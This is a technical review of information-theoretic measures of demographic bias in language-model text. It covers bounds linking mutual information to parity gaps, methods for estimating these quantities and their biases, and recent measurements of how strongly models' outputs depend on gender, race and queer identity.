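These proofs don't require z to be a list of numbers, so a generated text x can take its place. The limits then hold for any decision someone makes from that text, unless the decision-maker also sees the applicant's name or the prompt.

The limits also apply to one text at a time. Suppose a model writes ten independent texts about each person, and each carries 0.01 bits about gender. Together they can carry up to 0.1 bits, which allows a gap of up to 36.8 points. If the model chooses between two words each time, as in the worst case for a single text, a rule based on which word appears more often has a gap of about 28 points. A system that writes many documents about the same person therefore needs much lower mutual information per document to keep the same limit on the gap.

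An average over prompts can also hide a large gap on one of them. If 99 templates carry no information about gender and one reveals it completely, the average is 0.01 bits. The gap for that one template can be 100 points, which makes the average gap 1 point, well below the 11.8 that the table allows. Researchers who want to protect the people affected by every prompt have to report the highest values as well as the mean.

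### Error rates, entropy and ratios

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, had earlier derived a limit from errors in guessing the group. The balanced error rate is the average of two shares, the men whom a guesser takes for women and the women whom it takes for men. Their theorem states that no decision can have a gap larger than

1 − 2 × (lowest possible balanced error rate)

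and that the best guesser's own output reaches this limit. In the example with job words, the lowest balanced error rate is 35%, which gives 0.3. The limit is d in another form, and it doesn't change with the priors.

To use it, however, one has to find the best guesser, which assigns each person to a group according to whether a probability lies above or below a threshold. McNamara and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated probabilities can change these assignments. They therefore offer a second bound that uses the remaining uncertainty about the attribute:

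gap ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(H(a | x)) / max p(a)

Here h⁻¹ is the inverse of the binary entropy function for probabilities up to one half. With equal priors, this gives the same limits as the table. The example has a conditional entropy of 0.883 bits, which again gives a limit of about 0.40.

The second bound is loose when the priors are unequal. If 90% of prompts in the example are about men, the true gap is still 30 points, but the second bound gives 90, while the formula with α(1 − α) gives 42. The second bound would give 89 even if the text were independent of gender, because it depends on how confident a reader is, whether that confidence comes from the text or only from most prompts being about men.

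None of these results limits the ratio between two groups' selection rates. US employment regulators use this ratio in the "80 percent rule", which compares one group's selection rate with 80% of another's. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 1% of its texts about women and never in its texts about men, and the texts are otherwise the same. The mutual information is only 0.005 bits, and no rule can make the two groups' selection rates differ by more than 1 percentage point. But a rule that selects only texts with this phrase selects no men. McNamara and colleagues prove a separate bound for the ratio, which depends on the most revealing text instead of the average one. In the job-word example, that text is "nurse", and a rule that accepts only "nurse" selects men at a quarter of the rate for women.

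*FairSplit* (2026) replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares pairs of data points using a similarity function. It bounds the gap by a constant times the square root of this criterion. The constant rises from 2.8 for two equal groups to 7.9 for a 90/10 split, so this guarantee is also weaker when one group is rare. The bound applies to the outputs of one predictor, whereas a bound on I(x; a) covers every decision anyone could make from the text.

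### Guarantees from a finite sample

All the limits so far assume that we know the mutual information exactly. In practice we estimate it from a sample, and the sampling error can be larger than the small values that a useful guarantee requires.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, ask when an auditor can certify a parity gap from a sample without assuming anything about the population. They prove that this is possible only if the χ² mutual information between the representation and the person's features as a whole, not only the protected attribute, is finite. The error then shrinks with the square root of the sample size. χ² mutual information averages squared relative differences between distributions rather than log ratios.

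The difficulty arises when an encoder gives almost every person a unique representation. Most of the possible representations are then missing from the auditor's sample, and the missing ones could identify the group perfectly. Ordinary mutual information doesn't detect the problem. Gitiaux and Rangwala show this by constructing an encoder for which it is finite while the χ² version is infinite. They remedy the problem by adding random noise to the representation so that different people's representations overlap.

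Text has no direct equivalent of this kind of noise, but the obstacle is also smaller in a typical bias test. If an auditor fixes two prompts and can compute the probability of any text after each, both distributions are known and only the averaging is uncertain. The obstacle returns when the prompts contain real people's details, such as CVs, and the auditor sees only a sample of those prompts.

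*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) turns Gupta and colleagues' bound into a statistical test. The user chooses a maximum gap and an acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm trains an encoder on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute a confidence limit for an upper bound on the information. If this limit is below g at the chosen gap, the algorithm returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

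On census data with a maximum gap of 20 points, the threshold was 0.0044 nats, or about 0.006 bits. As promised, the gap exceeded the chosen maximum in fewer than 10% of trials. But the method achieved this by keeping the gap near zero, and the representations predicted income relatively poorly. One cause is the loose constant in g, and correcting it would raise the threshold to about 0.026 bits. A more serious cause is that the computable upper bound covers everything the representation reveals about a person, so the test penalises useful information as well as information about gender.

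For their main comparisons, the researchers relaxed the threshold. With a maximum gap of 8 points, they used 0.32 nats, more than 400 times the strict threshold of about 0.0007. The gap still stayed within its limit in at least 90% of trials, but the proof no longer applied. The guarantee is therefore achievable, but with a loss of accuracy that the researchers considered impractical.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, measured the gap directly instead of using the information bound. They trained an adversary to guess the attribute from the representation, then computed a confidence interval for the difference between the groups' rates on held-out data. On three datasets, with 20 training runs per setting, the gap stayed within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time. Each of six competing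 methods either exceeded the limit too often or predicted less accurately.

This guarantee assumes the best possible adversary. A trained network only approximates one, so the guarantee is subject to the same weakness of adversaries that Gupta and colleagues wanted to avoid. Any actual adversary gives a lower bound on d, while a reliable upper bound on the information gives an upper bound on d. The adversary's figure is closer to the true value in practice, but only the upper bound limits how well a better adversary could do.

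*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds how much a trained model's parity gap can differ between the training sample and the population, with limits that depend on the sizes of the groups. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) does the same for the mutual information between a model's decisions and the attribute. Its margin of error grows with the number of possible outputs multiplied by the number of groups, so the bound is workable for yes-or-no decisions but not for free text, which has far too many possible outputs.

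### The cost of removing the information

If the attribute is correlated with something that a user wants to predict, removing all trace of the attribute makes some prediction errors unavoidable. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated the minimum. Let y be a yes-or-no target and Δ the difference between the two groups' rates of y = 1. If a representation is independent of the attribute, the average uncertainty that remains about y is at least

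Δ × H(a)

This holds even if the original data determine y perfectly.

McNamara and colleagues' census data illustrate the formula. In the data, 67.1% of the people were men, and 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women had high incomes. Suppose everyone has a score, spread evenly from 0 to 100 within each gender, with the high earners at the low end. Everyone below 11.1 has a high income, no one above 30.8 does, and between the two only the men do. Outside this band, the score determines income. Inside it, predicting income means guessing gender, which has an entropy of 0.91 bits. The band contains 19.7% of people, so the average uncertainty about income is 0.18 bits. Zhao and colleagues' theorem implies that no representation independent of gender can leave less uncertainty.

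They also showed that a representation that keeps everything about y must carry at least I(a; y) bits about the attribute. In the census data, this minimum is only 0.037 bits, though predicting every income correctly would reproduce the gap of nearly 20 points. Removing those 0.037 bits also removes at least 0.18 of the 0.80 bits of information about income. This loss is largest when the groups are equal in size, because otherwise a predictor can make most of its errors on the smaller group.

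Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) show in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* that if a representation carries at most ε bits about the attribute a, its information about the task t can't exceed H(t | a) + ε. In some cases this limit can be reached, and each extra bit of permitted leakage then adds one bit of information about the task.

They also describe a case in which perfect parity makes a representation useless for every task. Suppose the only available fact about applicants is whether they took a career break, and that breaks are more common among women. Any representation built from this fact alone and independent of gender must also be independent of the career break, so it contains no information about the applicants. Allowing a little leakage solves this, but the limit must be chosen carefully. Their numerical examples use ε = 0.1,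 and with two equal groups, 0.1 bits would allow a gap of 37 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues' result also applies to text. If men and women hold different jobs, accurate biographies that state people's jobs carry at least as much information about gender as the jobs do. A model whose biographies have zero mutual information with gender must therefore leave out some of the jobs or get them wrong.

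## How is the quantity estimated for a real model?

The examples so far used invented models with a handful of possible outputs. A real model can write more texts than anyone could list, so a researcher usually has to estimate the mutual information between its text and an attribute. The available methods depend on how much access the researcher has to the model. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can read every probability it computes, while a customer of a commercial service may see only the finished text.

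### Exact sums over the vocabulary

The quantity can be computed exactly for a single token. The researcher runs the model once on each of two counterfactual prompts and gets two lists of next-token probabilities. Averaging the lists gives the mixture, and the KL divergence of each list from the mixture is a sum over the vocabulary. The result is only a lower bound on the mutual information for the whole text.

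Exact sums also work for longer phrases if the researcher allows only a few of them, as Stepanova and colleagues do with pairs of opposite continuations. A phrase with more tokens usually has a lower probability, so they divide each phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens before converting the pair into probabilities that sum to one.

This adjustment makes phrases of different lengths comparable, but it also shrinks the score. The maths example scores 0.001 bits with the adjustment. If each phrase has four tokens, the unadjusted probabilities of "good" are 61% for boys and 46% for girls, which give 0.016 bits. The adjusted score works for ranking stereotypes or models, but it can't be converted into a limit on unequal treatment, because the model doesn't choose between the phrases with the adjusted probabilities.

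### Sampling whole texts

For whole texts, researchers usually replace the exact sum with a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over a random sample. They generate texts from each prompt and have the model compute the probability of each text after both prompts. The weighted average of these two probabilities is p(x). The estimate is the average of log₂ [p(x | a) / p(x)] over the sample.

This estimate is unbiased (right on average) but noisy. In the example with three job words, the log-ratio is −1.32 bits when the prompt about a man produces "nurse" and +0.68 bits when the prompt about a woman does. The standard deviation of the log-ratio is 0.54 bits, compared with a true value of 0.117 bits. Even with 100 texts, the standard error is about 0.05 bits, nearly half the true value.

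The problem is worse for models that treat the groups almost equally. If the true value is 0.01 bits, the log-ratio for a single text has a standard deviation of about 0.17 bits. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 bits would take nearly 30,000 texts.

The same numbers can give a better estimate. A text's two probabilities determine p(a | x), so the model can serve as its own ideal classifier. The researcher can average KL[p(a | x) ‖ p(a)], which with equal priors is always between 0 and 1 bit. In the example, every "nurse" contributes 0.28 bits, every "doctor" 0.14 and every "teacher" zero, whichever prompt produced the word. The standard deviation falls to 0.11 bits, so the same precision requires about 1/25 as many texts.

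Amini and colleagues reduce the noise differently. The plain method uses one log-ratio per token, for the token the model drew. Their estimator keeps the sampled text but replaces each log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position. They prove that the resulting estimate is still unbiased and never negative, and that its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate. The extra sums add little to the running time because the model computes the next-token distributions anyway.

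They tested the estimator on GPT-2 by measuring the divergence between the model after and before training to write positive film reviews. Over 512 prompts, the plain method and theirs both gave an average of 6.76. With one sampled text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain method and 0.11 for theirs. The plain method would need about twice as many texts to match that. A popular alternative, which adds a correction term so that no estimate is negative, did much worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few texts had extreme probability ratios.

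To estimate mutual information with this estimator, the researcher compares each group's distribution with the mixture. The mixture's next-token distribution weights the groups by their probabilities given the text so far. Leaving these weights at one half is an easy mistake, and in the earlier example where a pronoun follows the job word, it gives 1.117 bits instead of 1.

The probabilities must also match the settings that produced the texts. For instance, lowering a model's temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. If a researcher samples texts at a low temperature but scores them with the model's original probabilities, the average is not the mutual information for either setting.

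### Labelling and counting

A researcher who has only finished texts can estimate mutual information by counting, but counting whole texts fails because long texts almost never repeat. If 100 texts about men and 100 about women are all different, each one occurs with only one gender, and the estimate is 1 bit even for a perfectly fair model. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes the same failure when researchers count the internal states of neural networks, and finds that the standard corrections don't fix it. A high share of categories with only one sample is a warning sign.

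The researcher first labels each text, for example as positive or negative, and counts how often each label occurs for each group. Putting the observed frequencies into the definition of mutual information gives an estimate of I(g; a), where g is the label and a is the protected attribute. The whole text carries at least as much information about the group as the label does.

Suppose 30 of 50 texts about men are positive, and 25 of 50 texts about women. The estimate is 0.007 bits. But a model that treated men and women identically would get about the same score on average. Random variation almost always makes the observed shares differ a little, and mutual information is never negative, so these chance differences can't cancel out. For a table with R rows, C columns and N outputs in total, the count estimate is too high by about

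(R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

on average. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives this from a classic result about entropy, which a sample tends to underestimate by an amount that grows with the number of categories. The joint table has more categories than its rows or columns alone, so its entropy is the most underestimated. Subtracting it from the other two entropies then makes the mutual information too high.

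If the two groups are the same size and the label is positive about half the time, the bias equals the mutual information that would result from a true difference of 1/√N between the groups' rates of positive labels.

| Outputs in total | Average upward bias (bits) | True gap with the same information (points) | Smallest observed gap that is significant at 5% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0072 | 10 | 20 |
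| 1,000 | 0.00072 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.000072 | 1 | 2 |

More categories make the overestimate larger. Bâ gives an example from motor insurance with three age classes and four classes of claim. The true mutual information is 0.014 bits, but with 100 drivers the estimate is too high by about 0.043 bits, an error about three times the true value.

Counting words instead of labels can produce thousands of categories. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two texts' word frequencies and finds that it depends on vocabulary size. Longer samples contain new words, so this bias shrinks more slowly than in a table with fixed categories.

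The simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, is to subtract the expected bias. In the example with 50 texts per group, this leaves an estimate of almost exactly zero. The correction removes the average error but not the random error, so a corrected score still needs a significance test. If label and group are independent, 2N ln 2 times the uncorrected estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (R − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom. Bâ checked this with 2,000 simulated 2×2 tables at each sample size. The scaled estimate should average 1, and it averaged 1.05 with 50 observations and 1.00 with 500.

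For a 2×2 table with 100 outputs, the 5% significance threshold is 0.028 bits, or a gap of about 20 percentage points. An audit of this size could easily miss a ten-point gap. The test also assumes independent outputs, which is doubtful if many of them come from the same few prompts.

Labelling errors usually lower the estimate. If a labeller is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are random and equally common for both labels and both groups, a ten-point gap between the groups appears as nine points, and the estimated information falls by about a fifth. A biased labeller can raise the estimate. For example, a sentiment classifier that gives lower scores to any text containing "she" would create a difference between texts that are otherwise equally positive.

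### Comparing with random splits

A formula for the bias isn't always available or reliable, especially when the score isn't mutual information or when the categories are rare words. Researchers can instead measure the effect of chance by randomly splitting the texts about one group and comparing the halves, which differ only by chance.

Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, compare German texts about women and men from eight models. For each word, they calculate the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in texts about women to its probability in texts about men. They then randomly split each gender's texts in half and calculate the same log-ratios between the halves. If the log-ratios between genders were no more spread out than those within a gender, the apparent gender differences would be due to chance or to something other than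 gender. The log-ratios between genders were more spread out, but only slightly.

It is hard to tell whether such a difference is significant. Gnadt and colleagues note that a t-test compares averages, while the evidence of bias is in how far the scores spread from zero. Under tests that compare whole distributions, almost every difference was significant, even when none was visible in graphs, because the samples were so large.

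The same method works for mutual information if the sample sizes match. Half a group has fewer texts than a whole group, so chance differences between halves are larger, and the bias of the count estimate doubles. A fair comparison therefore uses random samples of texts about men and about women that are the same size as the halves.

The other precaution is to split the texts by name, so that all the texts about one woman are in the same half. Gnadt and colleagues put common first names into many of their prompts, and found that names such as Greta and Muhamed sometimes led to references to famous people. A random split of texts about women puts some texts about Greta in each half, so the halves look alike. The comparison between genders has texts about Greta on only one side, so it counts the effect of her name as an effect of gender. Splitting by name would show how much difference names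 make on their own.

### Training a classifier

Labels discard most of a text. A classifier trained to predict the attribute from the full text can pick up more, and it needs only samples. Let q(a | x) be the probability that it gives to the attribute after reading the text. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(a | x) for the true attribute, and

H(a) − cross-entropy ≤ I(x; a)

*CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) credits this bound to Barber and Agakov. The bound falls short of the true mutual information by the average of KL[p(a | x) ‖ q(a | x)], which measures how far the classifier is from the ideal one. If the experimenter sets the attribute, H(a) is known exactly, so only the cross-entropy needs estimating.

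A weak or overconfident classifier makes the estimate too low. Suppose a classifier makes the same guesses as the ideal one in the job-word example, but gives "woman" 95% after "nurse" and "man" 95% after "doctor", instead of 80% and 71%. It is still right 65% of the time, but its cross-entropy is 1.08 bits, so the estimate is −0.08 bits. Researchers should therefore check whether the classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, as well as checking its accuracy. They should also calculate the cross-entropy on texts that the classifier didn't see in training. If it has memorised its training texts, the estimate on those texts can be close to 1 bit even if the language model is fair.

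In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that any method whose lower bound on mutual information holds with 99% confidence for every distribution will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. According to *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), the required sample size therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information.

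This limit is a serious obstacle to measuring hundreds of bits, such as the information that two halves of an image share. It doesn't matter for a binary attribute, because the true value can't exceed 1 bit and the limit is already more than 18 bits with only 50 samples. The difficulty in measuring bias is telling 0.01 bits from zero.

McAllester and Stratos suggest measuring large values of mutual information as a difference between two estimated entropies. For text x and gender a, that difference can be either H(x) − H(x | a) or H(a) − H(a | x). A sentence of a hundred characters has an entropy of roughly 70 bits, so a 1% error in H(x) or H(x | a) could be larger than the mutual information itself. Using H(a) − H(a | x) avoids subtracting two large numbers.

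### CLUB, an upper bound for training

Lower bounds are useful for showing that a model's text depends on gender, but they are risky to minimise as a training loss. Suppose a classifier has learned that "nurse" suggests a woman, and a developer trains the model to reduce the classifier's score. The model could switch from "nurse" to "caregiver" in texts about women. The score would fall because the classifier hasn't learned the new pattern, but a better classifier could still identify the gender just as often. Wang and colleagues reject lower bounds for this reason when they train GPT-2 to be less biased.

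They use an upper bound from Cheng and colleagues instead. CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, compares real pairs of text and attribute with shuffled ones:

I_CLUB = average of log₂ p(a | x) over real pairs − average of log₂ p(a | x) over shuffled pairs

In a shuffled pair, the attribute comes from a different, randomly chosen text. The score is positive if the text contains information about the attribute, because the real attributes are then more probable than the shuffled ones. Otherwise, shuffling makes no difference and the score is zero.

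The first average is −H(a | x), so subtracting −H(a) from it would give exactly the mutual information, I(x; a). The second average is at most −H(a), because the logarithm is concave and the average of log p(a | x) over texts is therefore never higher than the log of the average of p(a | x), which is log p(a). Subtracting the second average from the first therefore gives at least I(x; a). Cheng and colleagues prove that the difference equals I(x; a) only when text and attribute are independent.

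In the job-word example, the real pairs average −0.883 and the shuffled pairs −1.132, so CLUB is the difference, 0.249 bits, about twice the true 0.117. The excess is the KL divergence from shuffled pairs to real ones, the reverse of the direction that defines mutual information. It becomes infinite if a text with "he" or "she" reveals the gender with certainty, because a mismatched shuffled pair then has a probability of zero. CLUB can therefore be a worse measurement than the obvious upper limit of 1 bit. It makes more sense as a training loss, since reducing it to zero removes the dependence entirely.

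All of this requires the true p(a | x). Developers usually replace it with a trained classifier, and the result may no longer be an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues show that it still is one if the classifier's distribution is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the real pairs as to the shuffled ones. Otherwise, if the classifier's KL error is at most ε, the estimate differs from the mutual information by less than ε.

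That guarantee is weak when the classifier is inaccurate. A classifier that always answers 50–50 gives any text a CLUB score of zero, and the classifier's error is as large as the mutual information it fails to detect. A language model could therefore lower its score by confusing the classifier, as with "caregiver". Wang and colleagues update their classifier in every training iteration to keep up with changes in the model.

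They also apply the bound to the model's internal state at each position separately and add up the results. They assume that the information in all the states together can't exceed this sum, which isn't always true, as the earlier example with "good cook" and "bad driver" shows. The assumption is more likely to hold for internal states than for words because each state can summarise everything before it, but a state may not keep all of that information.

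### Scoring each prompt or pooling the texts

When a bias test uses many templates, averaging the scores of the separate templates is safer than pooling all the texts, because opposite biases can cancel in the pool. The chain rule shows exactly how much pooling loses. With c as the template, the information that text and template together carry about the group can be written in two ways:

I(c; a) + I(x; a | c) = I(x; a) + I(c; a | x)

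Counterfactual prompts use the same templates in the same proportions for every group, so the template alone reveals nothing and I(c; a) = 0. This leaves

I(x; a | c) = I(x; a) + I(c; a | x)

The last term is how much someone who has read the text would learn about the group by also seeing the template. It is never negative, so pooling can't raise the score. In the earlier example of two templates with opposite biases, this term was the full 0.117 bits.

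The estimate depends on the mix of prompt topics in each group. If most prompts about men concern football and most prompts about women concern fashion, the pooled texts will differ between the groups even if the model ignores gender.

Stepanova and colleagues calculate their score for each set of groups and phrases, then average the results. They also offer a signed score that shows the direction of an individual stereotype, but they advise against averaging it because opposite effects cancel out.

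When the researcher has only counts, however, scoring each template separately makes the upward bias much larger. Suppose a test has 100 templates, with 10 texts per group for each template, and every text is labelled positive or negative. Pooling the texts gives one table of 2,000 with a bias of 0.0004 bits. Separate tables have 20 texts each and a bias of about 0.036 bits, as much information as a 22-point gap between the groups. Averaging the 100 scores doesn't reduce this bias, because each is too high by about the same amount on average.

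Subtracting the expected bias from each table removes most of the bias. The remaining error is random, so it shrinks with averaging, from about 0.05 bits for one template to 0.005 for 100. The formula for the expected bias is only approximate for tables this small, but the bias can also be estimated directly by repeatedly shuffling the group labels within each template and recalculating the average, which keeps the number of texts in each table the same.

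## How strongly does the text of current models depend on demographic groups?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from about a thousandth of a bit to a full bit, the maximum for two equally likely groups. Much of this range arises because researchers asked the models to write different things and compared different parts of the output. The commercial models in these studies date from 2024. The newest model tested is Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), so the results don't cover the strongest systems of late 2026.

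### Stereotypes scored in bits

Stepanova and colleagues use the score closest to the textbook definition. They took stereotypes from BiasShades, a multilingual collection, and had two language models write roughly ten paraphrases of each, along with an opposite for every paraphrase. For instance, the opposite of "chatter constantly" is "are quiet and reserved". The resulting dataset has 150 to 193 stereotypes in each of English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. They tested nine versions of open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

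For K groups, the score is

I = (1/K) Σ KL(Y_g ‖ Y)

where Y_g is how the model divides its probability between the stereotype and its opposite for group g, and Y is what they call the "unbiased prior". The name suggests a fixed standard such as 50–50, but they define Y as the average of the groups' distributions. This is the mixture itself, so the extra term for a reference distribution is zero and the score is exactly the mutual information for equally likely groups. The prior also needn't be unbiased in the everyday sense. A model that gave "bad at math" a probability of 95% for boys and girls alike would score zero.

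Their figure of 0.007 bits for a shift from an even split to 45–55 is correct if one group moves to 45% and the other to 55%. If only one group moves, the average shifts toward it and the score is 0.0018 bits.

Stepanova and colleagues also derive an approximation for small differences. Let B be the difference between two groups in the log-odds of the stereotype against its opposite, and let p be the average probability of the stereotype. Then

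I ≈ p(1 − p) B² / (8 ln 2)

In the example about boys, girls and maths, B is 0.15 and p is about one half, which again gives 0.001 bits. Doubling B would quadruple the score, so a few strong stereotypes can dominate an average over many. The score also depends on the factor p(1 − p). If one of the two phrases is much more likely for everyone, with p at 90%, the same B produces only about a third of the score it would with p at one half.

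Among the 98 stereotypes available in all four languages, the type of stereotype (such as gender or nationality) explained 10% of the variation in scores, the language 6% and the model 4%. Most of the rest came from sources other than these factors and their combinations, including differences between individual stereotypes of the same type. A ranking of models by average score could therefore change with a different selection of stereotypes. For many models, stereotypes about people from particular regions were weaker in the other three languages than in English, but gender stereotypes hardly differed between languages. Models trained to follow instructions weren't consistently less biased than the versions without that training.

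### Attributes that models give to invented people

Scores are much higher when a model has to make up a person. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+) for a 200-word description of someone, followed by a list of attributes such as religion and political affiliation. Some prompts stated the group, as in "a Hispanic man", and others gave only a name, such as Juan. Most groups had 50 texts, but men and women had 500 each in the test with names.

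The researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attributes of each pair of groups. To get a score, they averaged the largest value for gender, the largest for race or ethnicity and the largest for generation. Recalculating two of the scores from the published percentages shows that the scores are in bits. The table gives their range across the four models.

| Attribute the model chose | Score when the prompt gave a name | Score when the prompt stated the group |
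|---|---|---|
| Political affiliation | 0.007–0.105 | 0.039–0.598 |
| Religion | 0.279–0.470 | 0.449–0.701 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.034–0.182 | 0.316–0.626 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.036–0.088 | 0.061–0.573 |

GPT-4o mini's score for religion with stated groups, 0.687 bits, is an average of very unequal values. The model made every White person Christian and 98% of Asian people Buddhist. It also made every Baby Boomer Christian and every Millennial unaffiliated. Religion identifies the group with certainty in both comparisons, so each contributes a full bit, while the comparison of men and women contributes only 0.06. The score also uses only the largest gaps, so it doesn't reflect that White, Black and Hispanic people were all Christian, with zero divergence between any two of those groups.

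The lowest score in the table, 0.007 bits, depends on three texts. When given names, GPT-4o mini made one man in 500 conservative, one Hispanic person in 50 and one Baby Boomer in 50. Nearly everyone else was liberal, so the score is close to zero. A low score doesn't mean that the profiles are realistic. In a separate comparison with US surveys, most of the political shares differed significantly from the real ones. With 50 texts per group, chance alone adds about 0.007 bits on average to a comparison of two groups on a two-valued label.

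The choice of labels can greatly change a score. For sexual orientation, homosexual and bisexual were merged into one category to match the available survey data. With names, GPT-4o mini made 7% of men and 11% of women heterosexual, a divergence of only 0.003 bits. But it made 60% of the men and none of the women homosexual, and 89% of the women bisexual. With three categories instead of two, the divergence for the same texts is 0.40 bits.

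### Topics, adjectives and products

A list of attributes leaves out most of what a model writes. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) instead compares the topics that come up in open-ended text. Four open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5, played one side of a conversation with a landlord, doctor, friend, professor or supervisor, or wrote a letter of recommendation. The prompts described one person with a phrase such as "gay man", "trans woman", "cis man" or just "man". Each model wrote 18,600 texts per setting. A program sorted the texts into topics, and the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' topic distributions.

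The topics differed significantly between demographic groups in all four models and all five settings. Conversations between doctors and queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of health problems. The texts about recommendations were much more alike, so the models' text didn't always focus on identity.

Ghosal and colleagues present the topic scores as plots, but they also ran a test whose results can be used to calculate a bound in bits. They removed all identity terms from the texts and trained a simple word-count classifier to predict whether the prompt was queer, explicitly non-queer (such as "cis man") or unmarked (such as "man"). For Gemma 3's conversations between friends, the classifier correctly identified 94% of the queer texts and 76% of the unmarked ones. It therefore labelled at most 24% of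 the unmarked texts queer, at least 70 percentage points below the rate for queer texts. If queer and unmarked prompts are equally likely, the earlier lower bound implies that the text carries at least 0.39 bits about which of the two was used.

The same calculation gives much less for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the housing conversations. The classifier identified 85% of queer texts and 33% of unmarked ones, which guarantees a gap of only 18 points and 0.02 bits of mutual information. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 queer phrases, nine explicitly non-queer ones and three unmarked ones, and training on such unequal groups can bias a classifier towards "queer" in unclear cases. Their conclusion that queer texts are easier to recognise therefore doesn't follow from the higher figure for those texts.

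Their test with human readers is more convincing. Three LGBTQ+ raters read each anonymised text, 204 from Gemma 3 and 204 from Llama 3.3 70B. A statistical model of their ratings estimated that 38% of Gemma's queer texts contained a clear sign of the person's identity, compared with 74% of Llama's.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger sample of text, about 350,000 children's bedtime stories that three small open-weight models wrote in eight languages. A fourth model listed the adjectives that described each main character, and the researchers compared those in stories for boys with those in stories for girls. In a check of 800 stories, the text at least partly supported 86% of the items the fourth model extracted.

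With Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence was higher in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One possible reason is that adjectives in the first three languages often change form with gender, so unless the analysis treats *curioso* and *curiosa* as the same word, the divergence reflects grammar as well as stereotypes. But grammar can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3 8B showed no such difference.

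The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed almost no tendency to give boys and girls different kinds of traits in its stories, but Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than to fairness. Its overall divergence between adjectives was still high in Swahili and Russian. Part of the Swahili divergence may be noise, because 41% of the model's Swahili outputs failed a check that they were in the right language, and having fewer valid stories increases the upward bias in a score based on word counts.

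Product recommendations seem to reveal even more about race. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products, with reasons, for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. They collected 15 responses per combination, 225 in all. Typical words included "rice" and "tea" in recommendations for Asian people, "hair" and "oil" in those for Black people, and "speaker" and "smartwatch" in those for White people.

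One study used Jensen–Shannon divergence to find the words that differed most between groups, but it reported only each word's share of the total divergence, not the total. Its classifier results are more useful for measuring how strongly the text depends on group. With explicit mentions of race and gender removed, a classifier distinguished recommendations for White people from those for another race with 98% accuracy. For gender, the accuracy was 70%. If the groups are equally large, these accuracies imply that the text carries at least 0.86 bits of information about race and 0.12 bits about gender. However, the samples are very small, and the accuracy for gender varied by 21 points.

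The prompt also told GPT-4o to explain why the person it described "would need or benefit from" each product. A model that follows this instruction has to look for a connection between the product and the group. The result therefore shows which associations the model uses when asked to tailor its answer, but can't show how much it would tailor its answer without being asked.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

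None of these divergences compares the groups' distributions over whole texts. The table lists what each study compares instead.

| Study | What the divergence compares | Which groups | How the study reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepanova and colleagues | Probabilities of two opposite phrases | All groups with their average | Plots, in bits |
| Wang, Brignac and colleagues | Labels that the model chose from a list | The most different pairs | 0.007 to 0.701 bits |
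| Ghosal and colleagues | Topics of texts | Each pair of three groups | Plots |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Counts of adjectives | Boys and girls | Plots |
| Xu and colleagues | Counts of all words | Each group with White people or with men | Each word's share of the total |

Stepanova and colleagues compare complete distributions, but only after restricting the model to two phrases. The other studies compare labels or counts. Apart from estimation error, the divergence between label distributions is a lower bound on the divergence between distributions of whole texts, and the size of the gap depends on the label.

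The shortfall can be very large for word counts. The divergence between two groups' word frequencies measures what a reader could learn from one randomly chosen word. Suppose every list of recommendations for one group contains "rice" exactly once among 200 words, and the lists for the other group never contain it but are otherwise the same. A whole list then identifies the group, which is 1 bit of information, but the divergence between the word frequencies is only 0.0025 bits.

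Topic scores are also hard to compare. Ghosal and colleagues ran the sorting program separately for each model and setting, so every score uses its own set of topics. They warn that their scores aren't comparable even between two of their own models. Ouyang and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm in their formula, so their values could be in bits or nats, which differ by a factor of 1.44.

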